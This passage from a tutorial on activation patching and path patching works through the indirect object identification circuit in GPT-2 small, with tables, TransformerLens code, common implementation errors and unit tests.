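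### Reading the heatmap

The standard heatmap shows the residual stream sweep, with positions across, layers down and recovery as colour. A student can work out some of its values in advance:

| Patched site | Recovery | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any position before S2, at any layer | 0 | The two runs are identical there |
| S2, before layer 0 | 1 | The token at S2 is the only difference between the prompts |
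| END, before layer 0 | 0 | Both prompts have " to" there |
| END, after layer 11 | 1 | The answer depends on nothing else |
| All positions at once, at any layer | 1 | The rest of the run is now the clean run |

If any of these is off by more than a rounding error, the code has a bug.

In the remaining cells, recovery is high at S2 in the early layers and shifts to END around layers 7 and 8. Patching the positions in between, such as "gave" and "drink", has almost no effect, so the information about the repeated name seems to move directly from S2 to END.

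Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information present before layer 2 is normally still there before layer 3, and patching either site restores it. The seven bright cells at S2 therefore don't represent seven separate steps. The rows where recovery changes are more informative, and the sweeps over attention and MLP outputs can then identify the components responsible. Recovery at S2 fades because heads have already copied the corrupted signal to END by layer 9, when restoring the clean value at S2 comes too late. The fading doesn't mean that the model erased anything at S2.

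The same kind of plot can show induction. StefanHex used a text that introduces "Alex Hart" and ends with a second "Alex", after which the model should predict "Hart". In a two-layer model, information about the first "Alex" moved to the position of "Hart" in layer 0 and from there to the last position in layer 1, as it would with a previous-token head and an induction head. In GPT-2 small, the same movement was spread over several layers. StefanHex also changed the second "Alex", but because it was the last token, patching it gave the other prompt's result at every layer. The corrupted token should therefore come before the end of the prompt.

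### Denoising and noising

The experiment so far is denoising, which puts clean values into a corrupted run to see what restores the answer. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run to see what breaks it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that takes input from two others, A and B. In an AND circuit, C gives the right answer only if both A and B are right, while in an OR circuit one of them is enough.

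| Patched component | AND, denoising | AND, noising | OR, denoising | OR, noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | No effect | Breaks | Restores | No effect |
| B alone | No effect | Breaks | Restores | No effect |
| C alone | Restores | Breaks | Restores | Breaks |

Denoising A in the AND circuit has no effect because B is still corrupted, and noising A in the OR circuit has no effect because B is still clean. A student who patches in only one direction could therefore miss two of the three components. The paper's entry for noising an OR circuit has "denoising" where it should have "noising".

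Denoising a late component can also hide the earlier ones. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a toy model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already includes the information the head copied. Noising finds the neuron, the head and both word embeddings. Denoising therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of sites that all the relevant information passes through, rather than the whole circuit.

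Running both noising and denoising adds little with the usual S2 flip. Nanda points out that the original and flipped prompts both require the model to identify an indirect object, so either could serve as the clean one. In the notebook, both batches contain the same eight prompts, so every noising run is also a denoising run with the two names swapped in the score. If the student rescales both results by the gap between clean and corrupted scores, the two heatmaps will be identical. To get different information from noising, the student can put a third name at S2.

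### Sufficiency and necessity

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. The earlier arena-in-12-weeks page inferred sufficiency or necessity directly from a successful patch. The newer version, *Finding circuits in language models*, is better worded and warns that the experiments "are not formal proofs of sufficiency or necessity".

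A successful denoising patch depends on what the two prompts share. Restoring head 9.9's clean query works because " Mary" and " John" are in the same positions in both prompts. In a sentence about Tom and James, the head would have no " Mary" to attend to, even with the same query.

Recovery can also rise because the patch damages the model. Suppose a patch removes all information about the names, so that " Mary" and " John" get equal logits. With the notebook's averages, the logit difference goes from −3.55 to 0, a recovery of 0.5, although the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two names' logits separately. A real repair should raise the logit for " Mary", while damage may only lower the logit for " John".

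Noising can underestimate a component because other heads may compensate for the loss. Even without compensation, patching and removing a component measure different things, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model. If a component adds 5 to the score on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, but removing it lowers the score by 5. If several components can each flip the answer when patched alone, the model could still do without any one of them.

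Patching one site at a time also misses some interactions. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish* (2026) calculates how much it misses in idealised cases. When the connection is affine (a linear map plus a constant), the method can't detect 30.0% of the dimensions of a class of cubic functions of two sites, or 71.4% with five sites. The first figure is 30.0% because three of the ten terms in a cubic polynomial in x and y (xy, x²y and xy²) contain both variables. If x and y are both 0 in the corrupted run, changing only one of them leaves all three terms at 0, and the AND circuit is a simple case of this.

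For the same reason, a patch with no effect is weak evidence that a site is irrelevant. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) present a browser tool in which beginners patch a model by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's. Their introduction to patching says that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else. This is too strong, since A in the AND circuit holds relevant information and patching it alone does nothing. They are more careful about positive results, which they limit to one site and one pair of prompts. They also note that a patch with no effect is informative to a researcher, but a learner can't distinguish it from a badly constructed prompt or a broken tool. Cells with known values help learners check for a broken tool. If patching S2 before layer 0 gives a recovery of 1, the patching code is at least working at that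 site.

### Common errors and their symptoms

The symptoms below follow from the procedure, for prompts that differ only at S2.

| Error | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Patching corrupted values into the corrupted run | Recovery is 0 everywhere |
| Patching clean values into the clean run | Recovery is 1 everywhere |
| Noising, but scoring with the denoising formula | Most cells are 1, and the important ones are near 0 |
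| Positions out of line after S2 | Cells to the right of S2 are not 0 before layer 0 |
| Clean and corrupted batches in different orders | Cells to the left of S2 are not 0 |
| A hook left attached | The clean prompt no longer gives its original score |
| A space at the end of the prompt | END is no longer " to" |

According to arena-in-12-weeks, "most bugs are swapped variables". It recommends sticking strictly to names such as `clean_cache` and `corrupted_tokens`, which should prevent the first two errors in the table.

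Patching code may not raise an error when the token positions in the two prompts are misaligned. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during training, cuts the saved activations to the length of the other prompt and copies the positions that overlap. If a replacement name splits into two tokens, code like this will still run, but every later position will receive the activation from a different word.

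Mismatched batch order causes a similar problem. The notebook makes its corrupted batch by swapping each pair of neighbouring prompts, so the rows of the two batches correspond. If a student shuffles only one batch, patching may put values from a sentence about Tom and James into one about Mary and John. If the shuffled batch is the corrupted one, its average logit difference will probably also be closer to 0 than to −3.55, because the code will be comparing names that don't appear in some of the prompts. Printing each row's two prompts side by side is a quick check.

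In TransformerLens, a hook is a function that reads or changes an activation during a run. `model.add_hook` attaches one until something removes it, so StefanHex advises always calling `model.reset_hooks()` afterwards. `model.run_with_hooks` removes its own hooks, but `run_with_cache` removes every hook when it finishes, including any that the student added earlier. A second call then runs the unmodified model, and the intervention appears to have stopped working.

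Two of the ten people who tried the first version of PatchLens, a tool built for beginners, lost confidence in it after prompts ending in a space gave misleading output. Lincroft and colleagues then changed the tool to clean up trailing spaces automatically.

### Heimersheim and Nanda's recommendations

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, used to find components that might matter, from confirmatory patching, used to test a proposed circuit. For exploration, they recommend patching one component at a time with prompts that differ in a single detail. To confirm a circuit, they recommend varying everything it is supposed to handle, noising all the components outside it at once, and checking that the model still gives the right answer.

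"How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching" generally favors patching over ablation, because a well-chosen pair of prompts changes only one piece of information. It also suggests calculating several metrics for every run and recording them in one table, with a row for each experiment and a column for each metric. When the metrics disagree, it gives the most weight to the logit difference. A metric can also come from inside the model. For example, a student could measure how much head 9.9 attends to " Mary" and look for the earlier heads that change it. The April 2024 version of the guide appears to be the latest.

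*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends patching some unrelated states as a control, which is easy to do in class. If patching a head unrelated to the names gives as much recovery as patching 7.9, the result for 7.9 is weak evidence. The text also recommends testing on prompts not used in the search. Even then, the result applies only to the kind of text in those prompts. Nanda describes a head in a four-layer model that acted as an induction head in one part of a circuit and as a previous-token head in another, so a narrower set of prompts could have shown only one of its roles.

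## Implementing path patching by hand

Restoring head 7.9's clean output at END moves the model's answer towards " Mary", but this doesn't show how the change reaches the logits. Head 7.9 might push the logits towards " Mary" directly, change head 9.9's query, or act through a head in layer 8. Path patching changes one of these routes and holds the others fixed. It is harder to code than activation patching, and arena-in-12-weeks makes it optional, ending the required work in *Finding circuits in language models* just before it.

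### Direct and total effects

The difference between patching a node and patching a path is easiest to see in a graph with three nodes:

```
B = 2A
C = A + B
```

Suppose A changes from 0 to 1.

| What changes | A as B reads it | A as C reads it | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The node A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only the path A → C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the path A → B → C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

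The total effect of A on C is 3, of which 1 is direct and 2 is indirect through B. Activation patching measures the total effect. If A is head 7.9, B is head 9.9 and C is the logit difference, a student who wants to know 7.9's effect through 9.9 needs the last row.

The two path effects add up to the total here because C is a sum. If C were A × B, it would behave like the AND circuit in the previous section, and changing either path alone from 0 to 1 would do nothing. Attention multiplies and normalises its inputs, so students shouldn't expect the path effects in GPT-2 small to add up.

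### The four passes

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, a form of noising, in the IOI paper. It needs a sender head, one or more receivers and two prompts. The original prompt is the Mary and John sentence, and the new prompt is its ABC version, with three unrelated names.

1. Run the new prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from the new prompt, hold every other head at its saved output from the original, and record what arrives at the receivers.
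4. Run the original prompt once more with nothing frozen, and replace only the receivers' inputs with the recorded ones.

The third pass blocks routes from the sender to the receivers that go through another head. In the fourth pass, the sender has its original output again, so the earlier change to that output can reach the logits only through the receivers. The result is the change in logit difference between the second and fourth passes.

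This function carries out the four passes for prompts built from one template:

```
torch.set_grad_enabled(False)

def path_patch(orig, new, sender, pos, receivers={}):
    is_z = lambda name: name.endswith("hook_z")
    _, new_cache  = model.run_with_cache(new,  names_filter=is_z)
    _, orig_cache = model.run_with_cache(orig, names_filter=is_z)
    layer, head = sender
    saved = {}

    def freeze(z, hook):                  # [batch, pos, head, d_head]
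        z[:] = orig_cache[hook.name]
        if hook.layer() == layer:
            z[:, pos, head] = new_cache[hook.name][:, pos, head]
        return z

    def save(x, hook):
        saved[hook.name] = x.clone()

    def patch(x, hook):
        for h in receivers[hook.name]:
            x[:, :, h] = saved[hook.name][:, :, h]
        return x

    logits = model.run_with_hooks(orig, fwd_hooks=
        [(is_z, freeze)] + [(name, save) for name in receivers])
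    if not receivers:
        return logits                     # sender to final residual stream
    return model.run_with_hooks(orig, fwd_hooks=
        [(name, patch) for name in receivers])
```

In TransformerLens, `hook_z` holds each head's weighted sum of values, just before W_O turns it into the head's output. Freezing `hook_z` freezes that output, but the head still computes its query, key and value from the residual stream, so the third pass can record them even though the receiver is frozen.

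Freezing the heads also stops information from moving between positions. If the student patches the sender at position 14, the residual stream can change only at that position during the third pass, so the code doesn't need a separate receiver position.

### From a head to the final residual stream

ARENA teaches this variant first because it is the simplest. The receiver is the residual stream after the last layer, which the model turns directly into logits, so the logits from the third pass are already the answer and the fourth pass is unnecessary. For head 9.9 in the Mary and John sentence, the call is:

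```
path_patch(orig, new, (9, 9), 14)
```

Running this for all 144 heads takes 146 passes if the student moves the two caching runs outside the loop. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts and found that only a few heads in the last layers had large effects.

Direct logit attribution gives a head's whole direct contribution on one prompt, while path patching gives the difference between its contributions on two prompts.

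### From a head to a later head's query, key or value

For these variants, the student names the receivers and which of their inputs to replace:

```
# 7.9 at END to the queries of the three name movers
path_patch(orig, new, (7, 9), 14,
           {"blocks.9.attn.hook_q": [6, 9], "blocks.10.attn.hook_q": [0]})

# 3.0 at S2 to the values of 7.9
path_patch(orig, new, (3, 0), 10, {"blocks.7.attn.hook_v": [9]})
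```

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and changed the sender's position at each stage:

| Sender's position | Receivers | What the test looks for |
|---|---|---|
| END | Final residual stream | Heads that write the answer |
| END | Name movers' queries | Heads that direct the name movers' attention |
| S2 | S-inhibition heads' values | Heads that supply the repeat signal |
| S1+1 | Induction heads' keys | Previous-token heads |

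"Interpretability in the Wild" chose the name movers' queries by reasoning, without testing all three inputs. The values seemed to carry only the names, and "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task. A student can check the keys by moving the sender to position 2 and replacing `hook_q` with `hook_k`.

*Interpretability in the Wild* reports patching the queries, keys and values of the S-inhibition heads separately and finding that the values mattered most. The keys also had an effect, and for the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 it was opposite to the effect through the values. Patching the whole head would have mixed the two effects.

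These results isolate direct effects only as far as the receiver. The fourth pass recomputes everything after it. If 7.9 changes 9.9's query, 9.9 writes something different at END, which may change the outputs of heads in layers 10 and 11. The result combines all these effects.

### Freezing or recomputing MLPs and layer norm

Wang and colleagues froze the attention heads but let the model recompute the MLPs and layer norms, so their "direct" path from head 7.9 to 9.9's query also includes changes that pass through MLP 7 or MLP 8. A change can pass through or skip each MLP, which gives four routes. There are eight routes from 9.9 to the final residual stream, because three MLPs come after 9.9, and sixteen from 3.0 to 7.9's values.

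In the small graph, if B is an MLP between A and C, recomputing it gives an effect of 3 and freezing it gives 1. Both values are correct, but they measure different effects. Recomputing MLPs finds heads that influence the receiver without another head in between, which suits a circuit made only of heads. Freezing them finds heads whose own output affects the receiver directly.

The choice probably matters in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that the model still performed well on the task when they removed any single MLP except the first, but failed when they removed all the MLPs after the first. A student can compare the two settings by adding a hook on `hook_mlp_out` that restores the original values in the third pass. If an effect disappears, it went through an MLP.

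Layer norm raises a smaller version of the same question. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so a change in one direction affects all the others. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and layer norm divides it by its length, 5, to give (0.6, 0.8). If the patch changes the first number to 0, the length becomes 4 and the result is (0, 1). The second number has risen from 0.8 to 1, although the sender wrote nothing there. Freezing the scale at 5 would have kept it at 0.8.

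A head can therefore change the logit difference slightly without writing anything towards either name. In TransformerLens, a hook on `hook_scale` can hold the scale fixed. With both the MLPs and the scales frozen, the third pass changes the receiver's input by the difference between the sender's two outputs, divided by the scale. The write-up should state which settings the student used, since two correct implementations with different settings can give different results.

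### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths from input to output. To test a hypothesis about which paths matter, they feed a different input to every other path and check whether the output stays the same. Wang and colleagues instead patched the route they were interested in and looked for a change.

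To give each path its own input, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy every node that has more than one reader, until each path starts from a separate copy of the input. They call this operation Treeify. It turns the small graph into:

```
C = A₁ + 2A₂
```

A₁ feeds the direct path and A₂ feeds the path through B. Suppose the original input is 1 and the alternative is 0. To test the hypothesis that only the direct path matters, we keep A₁ at 1 and set A₂ to 0. C falls from 3 to 1, so the unexplained effect is 2. Setting both to 0 would lower C by 3, so the hypothesis explains 1 − 2/3, or 33%. The hypothesis that only the path through B matters would explain 67%.

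A network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add to a residual stream has four paths:

```
output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀
```

To test whether f₁ is unaffected by f₀'s output, the student changes only x₃. Replacing f₀'s output everywhere would also change x₁'s path, so the student couldn't tell the effects of the two paths apart.

All the unimportant paths get the same alternative input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of three components that compute the same thing, followed by one that averages them. If all three get the same alternative input, the average is a value the model could produce on a real prompt, but if they get different inputs, the average may be unlike anything later layers normally receive. So students who patch several senders at once should take all the senders' outputs from the same ABC prompt.

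Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried path patching on induction in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, using 100,000 passages of web text. Head 0.0 was the previous-token head, and 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads. On their scale, 0% is as inaccurate as assuming the induction heads don't matter, and 100% matches the original model's loss on every example.

| Paths into the induction heads that count as important | Explained |
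|---|---|
| Current token to queries, source token to values, 0.0 to keys | 28.2% |
| The same information arriving through other layer-0 heads as well | 48.6% |
| Up to three recent tokens for the queries and keys | 55.2% |
| The source token itself for the keys of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

The first row is the textbook account of induction, which explains little more than a quarter of what these heads do on ordinary text. The researchers found the last addition by checking which tokens the patched model predicted worse. Many were names that had already appeared, such as "Bat", the first piece of "Batiste". They proposed that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning it raises the probability of earlier tokens that tend to repeat, whatever came before them. In one passage containing "Newport Folk", the original model predicted "Folk" when "Newport" appeared again, but the next word was "Jazz". The patched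 model did better there because it was worse at induction.

Adding paths can raise a hypothesis's score without making it more useful, because a hypothesis that includes every path scores 100% by definition. The test also measures whether the listed paths are sufficient, not whether the list is complete. If five identical components decide an answer by majority vote, a hypothesis that lists any three of them will pass the test.

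The alternative input determines what the test can detect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 42-", which it usually continues with another number. Replacing the number with a different one on the paths through head 5.6 left the probability of a numerical continuation at 88%. Adding noise to the number instead lowered that probability to 82.5%. They suggest that this head helps recognise that the token is a number, which stays true when one number replaces another.

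### Following one complete path

In the fourth pass, a changed receiver can affect the logits by many routes. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, present a method called Isolating Path Effects that measures only one. To see the difference, add a node to the small graph:

```
B = 2A
C = A + B
D = B + C
```

If A changes from 0 to 1, D changes by 5. Patching the edge from A to B raises B by 2, and D then rises by 4, because B's change reaches D both directly and through C. IPE scores the two paths separately:

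| Path | Change in D |
|---|---|
| A → B → D | 2 |
| A → B → C → D | 2 |
| A → C → D | 1 |

IPE does this by passing a change along the path. At each node, it adds the incoming change to that node's normal input, computes the output, and subtracts the normal output:

```
change_out = f(input + change_in) − f(input)
```

Only the next node on the path receives the difference as a change to its input. For a path from head 7.9 through head 9.9's query to the logits, the score would exclude any effect through head 10.7. An MLP's effect counts only if the MLP is on the path. The calculation runs only the nodes on the path, so scoring one path takes much less compute than running the whole model.

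There are too many paths to score them all, so Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits and extend a path only if its score exceeds a threshold. They assume that a longer path contributes at most as much as the shorter one it extends, so the search could miss a path whose effect appears only when it is traced further back. Lowering the threshold finds more of the circuit, but the computation required grows exponentially.

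On indirect object identification, IPE recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the published circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. These figures don't count extra components the search included. On a public benchmark for finding circuits, the version of IPE that used alternative prompts scored 2.24 on circuit performance in GPT-2 small, compared with 2.30 for patching one edge at a time. Both had a distance of 0.02 from the full model. On the larger Qwen-2.5, IPE scored 0.35 and edge patching scored 1.21.

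These results don't show that scoring whole paths finds better circuits. The benchmark wasn't an ideal test, though, because it scores edges, which meant Brunello and colleagues had to add up the scores of all the paths that shared an edge. For a class, IPE is most useful as a second measurement of a route that path patching has already found. A large gap between the two measurements suggests that other components react to the receiver.

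### Errors and unit tests

Most of these mistakes produce plausible numbers instead of an error message. When the new prompt has three unrelated names, their symptoms follow from the procedure.

| Error | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate heads not frozen | 7.9 and 8.6 seem to have large direct effects on the logits | In pass 3, every head except the sender matches its original output |
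| Original and new caches swapped | Most senders cause a similar large drop | In pass 3, the stream before the sender's layer matches the original run |
| Sender patched at every position | Heads gain effects from positions outside the intended route | The recorded input differs from the original only at the chosen position |
| Receiver in the same layer as the sender or an earlier one | The effect is exactly 0 | The receiver's layer number is higher |
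| Sign reversed | 9.9 seems to hurt and 10.7 to help | Patching 9.9 to the logits lowers the logit difference, and patching 10.7 raises it |
| Heads still frozen in pass 4 | Every effect is exactly 0 | Replacing a receiver's query with random numbers changes the logits |
| Freezing hook overwrites the sender | Every effect is exactly 0 | In pass 3, the sender matches its output on the new prompt |

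An effect of exactly 0 usually means that no route exists or that the code has cut it, because a head with little influence gives a small nonzero number. With the three name movers as receivers, senders in layers 10 and 11 must score 0, and senders in layer 9 can act only through 10.0. A student who tests whether 9.9 affects the query of 8.6 will always get 0, however important 9.9 is.

It is easy to swap the caches by mistake when adapting existing code. The activation patching helper in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.patching* takes `corrupted_tokens` and `clean_cache`, so it puts clean values into a corrupted run, which is called denoising. Wang and colleagues do the reverse, putting values from the altered prompt into a run on the original. Path patching works in either direction, but the signs differ. Patching a route that helps the model choose "Mary" lowers the logit difference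 in their plots and raises it in a denoising plot. Naming the variables `orig` and `new`, as in the code above, removes the need to remember which prompt counts as clean.

Three tests check the function as a whole. The first passes the same prompt as both `orig` and `new`, which should leave the logits unchanged for every sender and receiver. This test catches leftover hooks, but it can't detect swapped caches because both caches are identical.

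For the second test, the student replaces the outputs of all 144 heads at END with those from the new prompt and recomputes the MLPs. The logits at END should then match the new prompt's logits, because both prompts have " to" in the same position and only heads can bring in information from other positions, so nothing from the original sentence remains at END. If the student freezes the MLPs instead, the logits should not match.

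The third test compares the function with direct logit attribution. With the MLPs and the final layer-norm scale s frozen, the change in the logit difference should equal:

```
(new output − original output) / s · (u_Mary − u_John)
```

Here, the outputs are the sender's outputs at the END position. Any gap beyond rounding error means the change is taking another route. The three-node graph is also worth coding as a test, because a correct implementation must return 3, 1 and 2.

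### Checking a short recipe

The week 8 notes from Northeastern University give a four-step version of path patching, with head 3.2 as component A and head 7.5 as component B. The student runs the corrupted prompt up to B, replaces A's output with its clean output, lets B read the modified residual stream, and then continues the "forward pass normally". As written, these steps don't isolate the direct path.

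The main problem is that A's clean output stays in the residual stream after B, so it also reaches the MLP in layer 7, every later layer and the logits. In the three-node graph, changing A only along the route through B should raise C by 2. The recipe also passes the new value of A directly to C, so C rises by 3, the same as in ordinary activation patching.

The timing of the replacement is also ambiguous. If the student swaps A's contribution to the stream only when the pass reaches layer 7, the heads in layers 4 to 6 have already run on corrupted values, so the change can't reach B through them. But the usual method, a hook on the head itself, makes the change in layer 3, where the heads in layers 4 to 6 can read it and pass it on to B.

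In the more general description just above these steps, the instructors correctly replace only A's contribution to B's input. To do this, the student should freeze the heads between A and B, save B's input, and patch it into a fresh corrupted run. The student can quickly test the implementation by holding B's output fixed in the final run, which should make the effect exactly 0. With the short recipe it usually won't be 0, because A can still affect the logits through paths that bypass B.

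In the "Path Patching Validation" step of the class exercise on puns, students patch whole heads. This measures the combined effect of every path out of those heads, so it doesn't test individual paths either. The notes also use the name movers as an example of K-composition, although Wang and colleagues traced the signal through the name movers' queries. Students can check this by patching the output of the S-inhibition heads at END into the name movers' queries and then into their keys. The keys at " Mary" and the first " John" can't change, since both names come before END.

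## Assembling the full indirect object identification circuit

Path patching finds one link at a time, so Wang and colleagues repeated it, working backwards from the logits, until they had 26 heads in seven classes. The table lists the classes in the same order, and its last column shows where each class's output has its main effect.

| Class | Heads | Writes at | Reads from | Output goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
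| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Names, mainly IO | Logits, with the opposite sign |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies | Logits, mostly when the name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Name movers' queries |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | S-inhibition heads' values |
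| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | S-inhibition heads' values |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Induction heads' keys |

The older count of 28 heads comes from a 2022 workshop version by Wang and colleagues. Students should copy the list from the later paper rather than ask a chatbot for it. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), a language model listed the circuit's heads from memory and put 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate-token heads, but 1.4 isn't in the circuit and 2.2 is a previous-token head.

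### Name movers copy the answer

Patching to the logits shows that heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 push the answer towards "Mary", but not that they do it by copying. Wang and colleagues found that, on average, the three heads put 0.59 of their attention at END on the indirect object. They also found, over 500 samples, that the more attention a head gave a name, the further its output pointed towards that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

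The other check measures whether a head copies a name, regardless of where the head attends. "Interpretability in the Wild" takes the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and converts the result to logits, as if the head had attended only to that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name is among the top five tokens. All three name movers score above 95%, while an average head scores below 20%.

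Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower their logits. They had a copy score of 98% with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's prediction to avoid large losses when it is wrong.

### S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries

Something must make the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Patching from END into their queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which on average put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". When Wang and colleagues patched the routes from all four heads into those queries at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

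The inhibition signal acts on the mover heads' queries, so this is Q-composition rather than the K-composition described in Northeastern University's notes. K-composition occurs earlier in the circuit, where the previous-token heads supply the induction heads' keys. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reproduces the circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and describes the inhibition signal the same way.

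Merullo and colleagues also tested the mechanism on a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one. GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. They then forced three inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours, which should steer the mover heads away from them. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and to 93.7% when they also forced a negative mover head to attend to the wrong colours. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell, as expected from the account of the Mary and John circuit.

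Each S-inhibition head has a fairly small effect on its own, so automated searches can miss some of them. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, failed to recover all four heads when it kept only a small part of the model.

### The token signal and the position signal

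S-inhibition heads carry two kinds of information to END. The token signal identifies the repeated name, so the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it appears. The position signal identifies where that name first appeared, so the name movers attend less to that position, whichever name is there.

Wang and colleagues separated the position signal from the name signal by patching in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. The results fit the formula 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the opposite one. The value of t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence.

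| Position signal | Token signal | Measured logit difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Original | Unrelated name | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| Original | Other name | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Opposite | Original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Opposite | Unrelated name | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Opposite | Other name | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The position signal has more than twice the weight of the token signal. Every measured value is higher than the value the formula gives, so adding a constant of about 0.28 would remove most of the remaining error.

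The position signal comes largely from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from prompts with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop that patching the S-inhibition heads caused. Patching in outputs from prompts that changed the repeated name but kept its position caused less than 8% of that drop. The S-inhibition heads probably get the token signal from S2 itself, since the token there is already "John".

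Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the model represents the position. Lengthening the start of the prompt left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.56 before patching and 3.57 after), so the representation probably wasn't a count from the start of the text. They expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John".

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a simpler answer, which was whether the repeated name came before or after "and". They split the output of attention layer 5 into features and removed them one at a time. Removing three of them had a noticeable effect, and all three seemed to respond to repeated words that had earlier appeared next to "and".

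They then tested this idea without the features. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from other prompts. These prompts had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting those outputs to zero gives 0%. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. This is good evidence against distance as the main signal, at least for these two layers.

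### Three classes detect the repeat

Patching from S2 into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", while the induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the token after it. Patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" then identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the preceding token.

These heads behave the same way outside the task. On a block of 100 random tokens repeated once, heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the two highest previous-token scores.

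Patching the S-inhibition heads' keys revealed the other three heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are less clear. For instance, 5.8 attends to "went" more than to any other token except the first, but with a weight below 0.1. Head 0.10 attends to the earlier copy of a repeated name in ordinary text but doesn't stand out on random tokens.

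The circuit includes head 5.5 but not 5.1, which also scores highly on repeated random blocks. Kissane and colleagues found that 5.1 mainly responds when at least two tokens in a row match, while 5.5 needs only one. In the Mary and John sentence, "and" comes before the first "John" and a comma before the second, so only one token matches. This probably explains why 5.1 isn't in the circuit.

The circuit uses these induction heads to signal that a name has repeated rather than to supply the answer. In Northeastern's version, where "Mary" repeats, they would attend to "and", the token after the first "Mary". This could indicate which side of "and" the repeated name was on, so induction heads may produce part of the position signal.

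The evidence for these early classes is weaker than for the name movers. Wang and colleagues didn't check the weights to see whether the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens and copy their positions. They also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2.

### Rebuilding the circuit in code

ARENA's notebook has a section on replicating the full circuit, which *Finding circuits in language models* makes optional. The main tool is a function, F, that keeps some heads at some positions and knocks out the rest by replacing each head's output with its average over ABC prompts. F then returns the average logit difference.

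In the code below, `ioi` and `abc` hold prompts from one template with the same token positions as the Mary and John sentence. `io` and `s` hold the token numbers of the correct and repeated names.

```
is_z = lambda name: name.endswith("hook_z")
_, abc_cache = model.run_with_cache(abc, names_filter=is_z)
means = {name: z.mean(0) for name, z in abc_cache.items()}

circuit = {
    14: [(9,6), (9,9), (10,0), (10,7), (11,10),             # END
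         (9,0), (9,7), (10,1), (10,2), (10,6), (10,10),
         (11,2), (11,9), (7,3), (7,9), (8,6), (8,10)],
    10: [(0,1), (0,10), (3,0), (5,5), (5,8), (5,9), (6,9)], # S2
    5:  [(2,2), (4,11)],                                    # S1+1
}
M = torch.ones(12, 15, 12, dtype=torch.bool, device=model.cfg.device)
C = torch.zeros_like(M)                   # [layer, position, head]
for pos, heads in circuit.items():
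    for layer, head in heads:
        C[layer, pos, head] = True

def F(keep):
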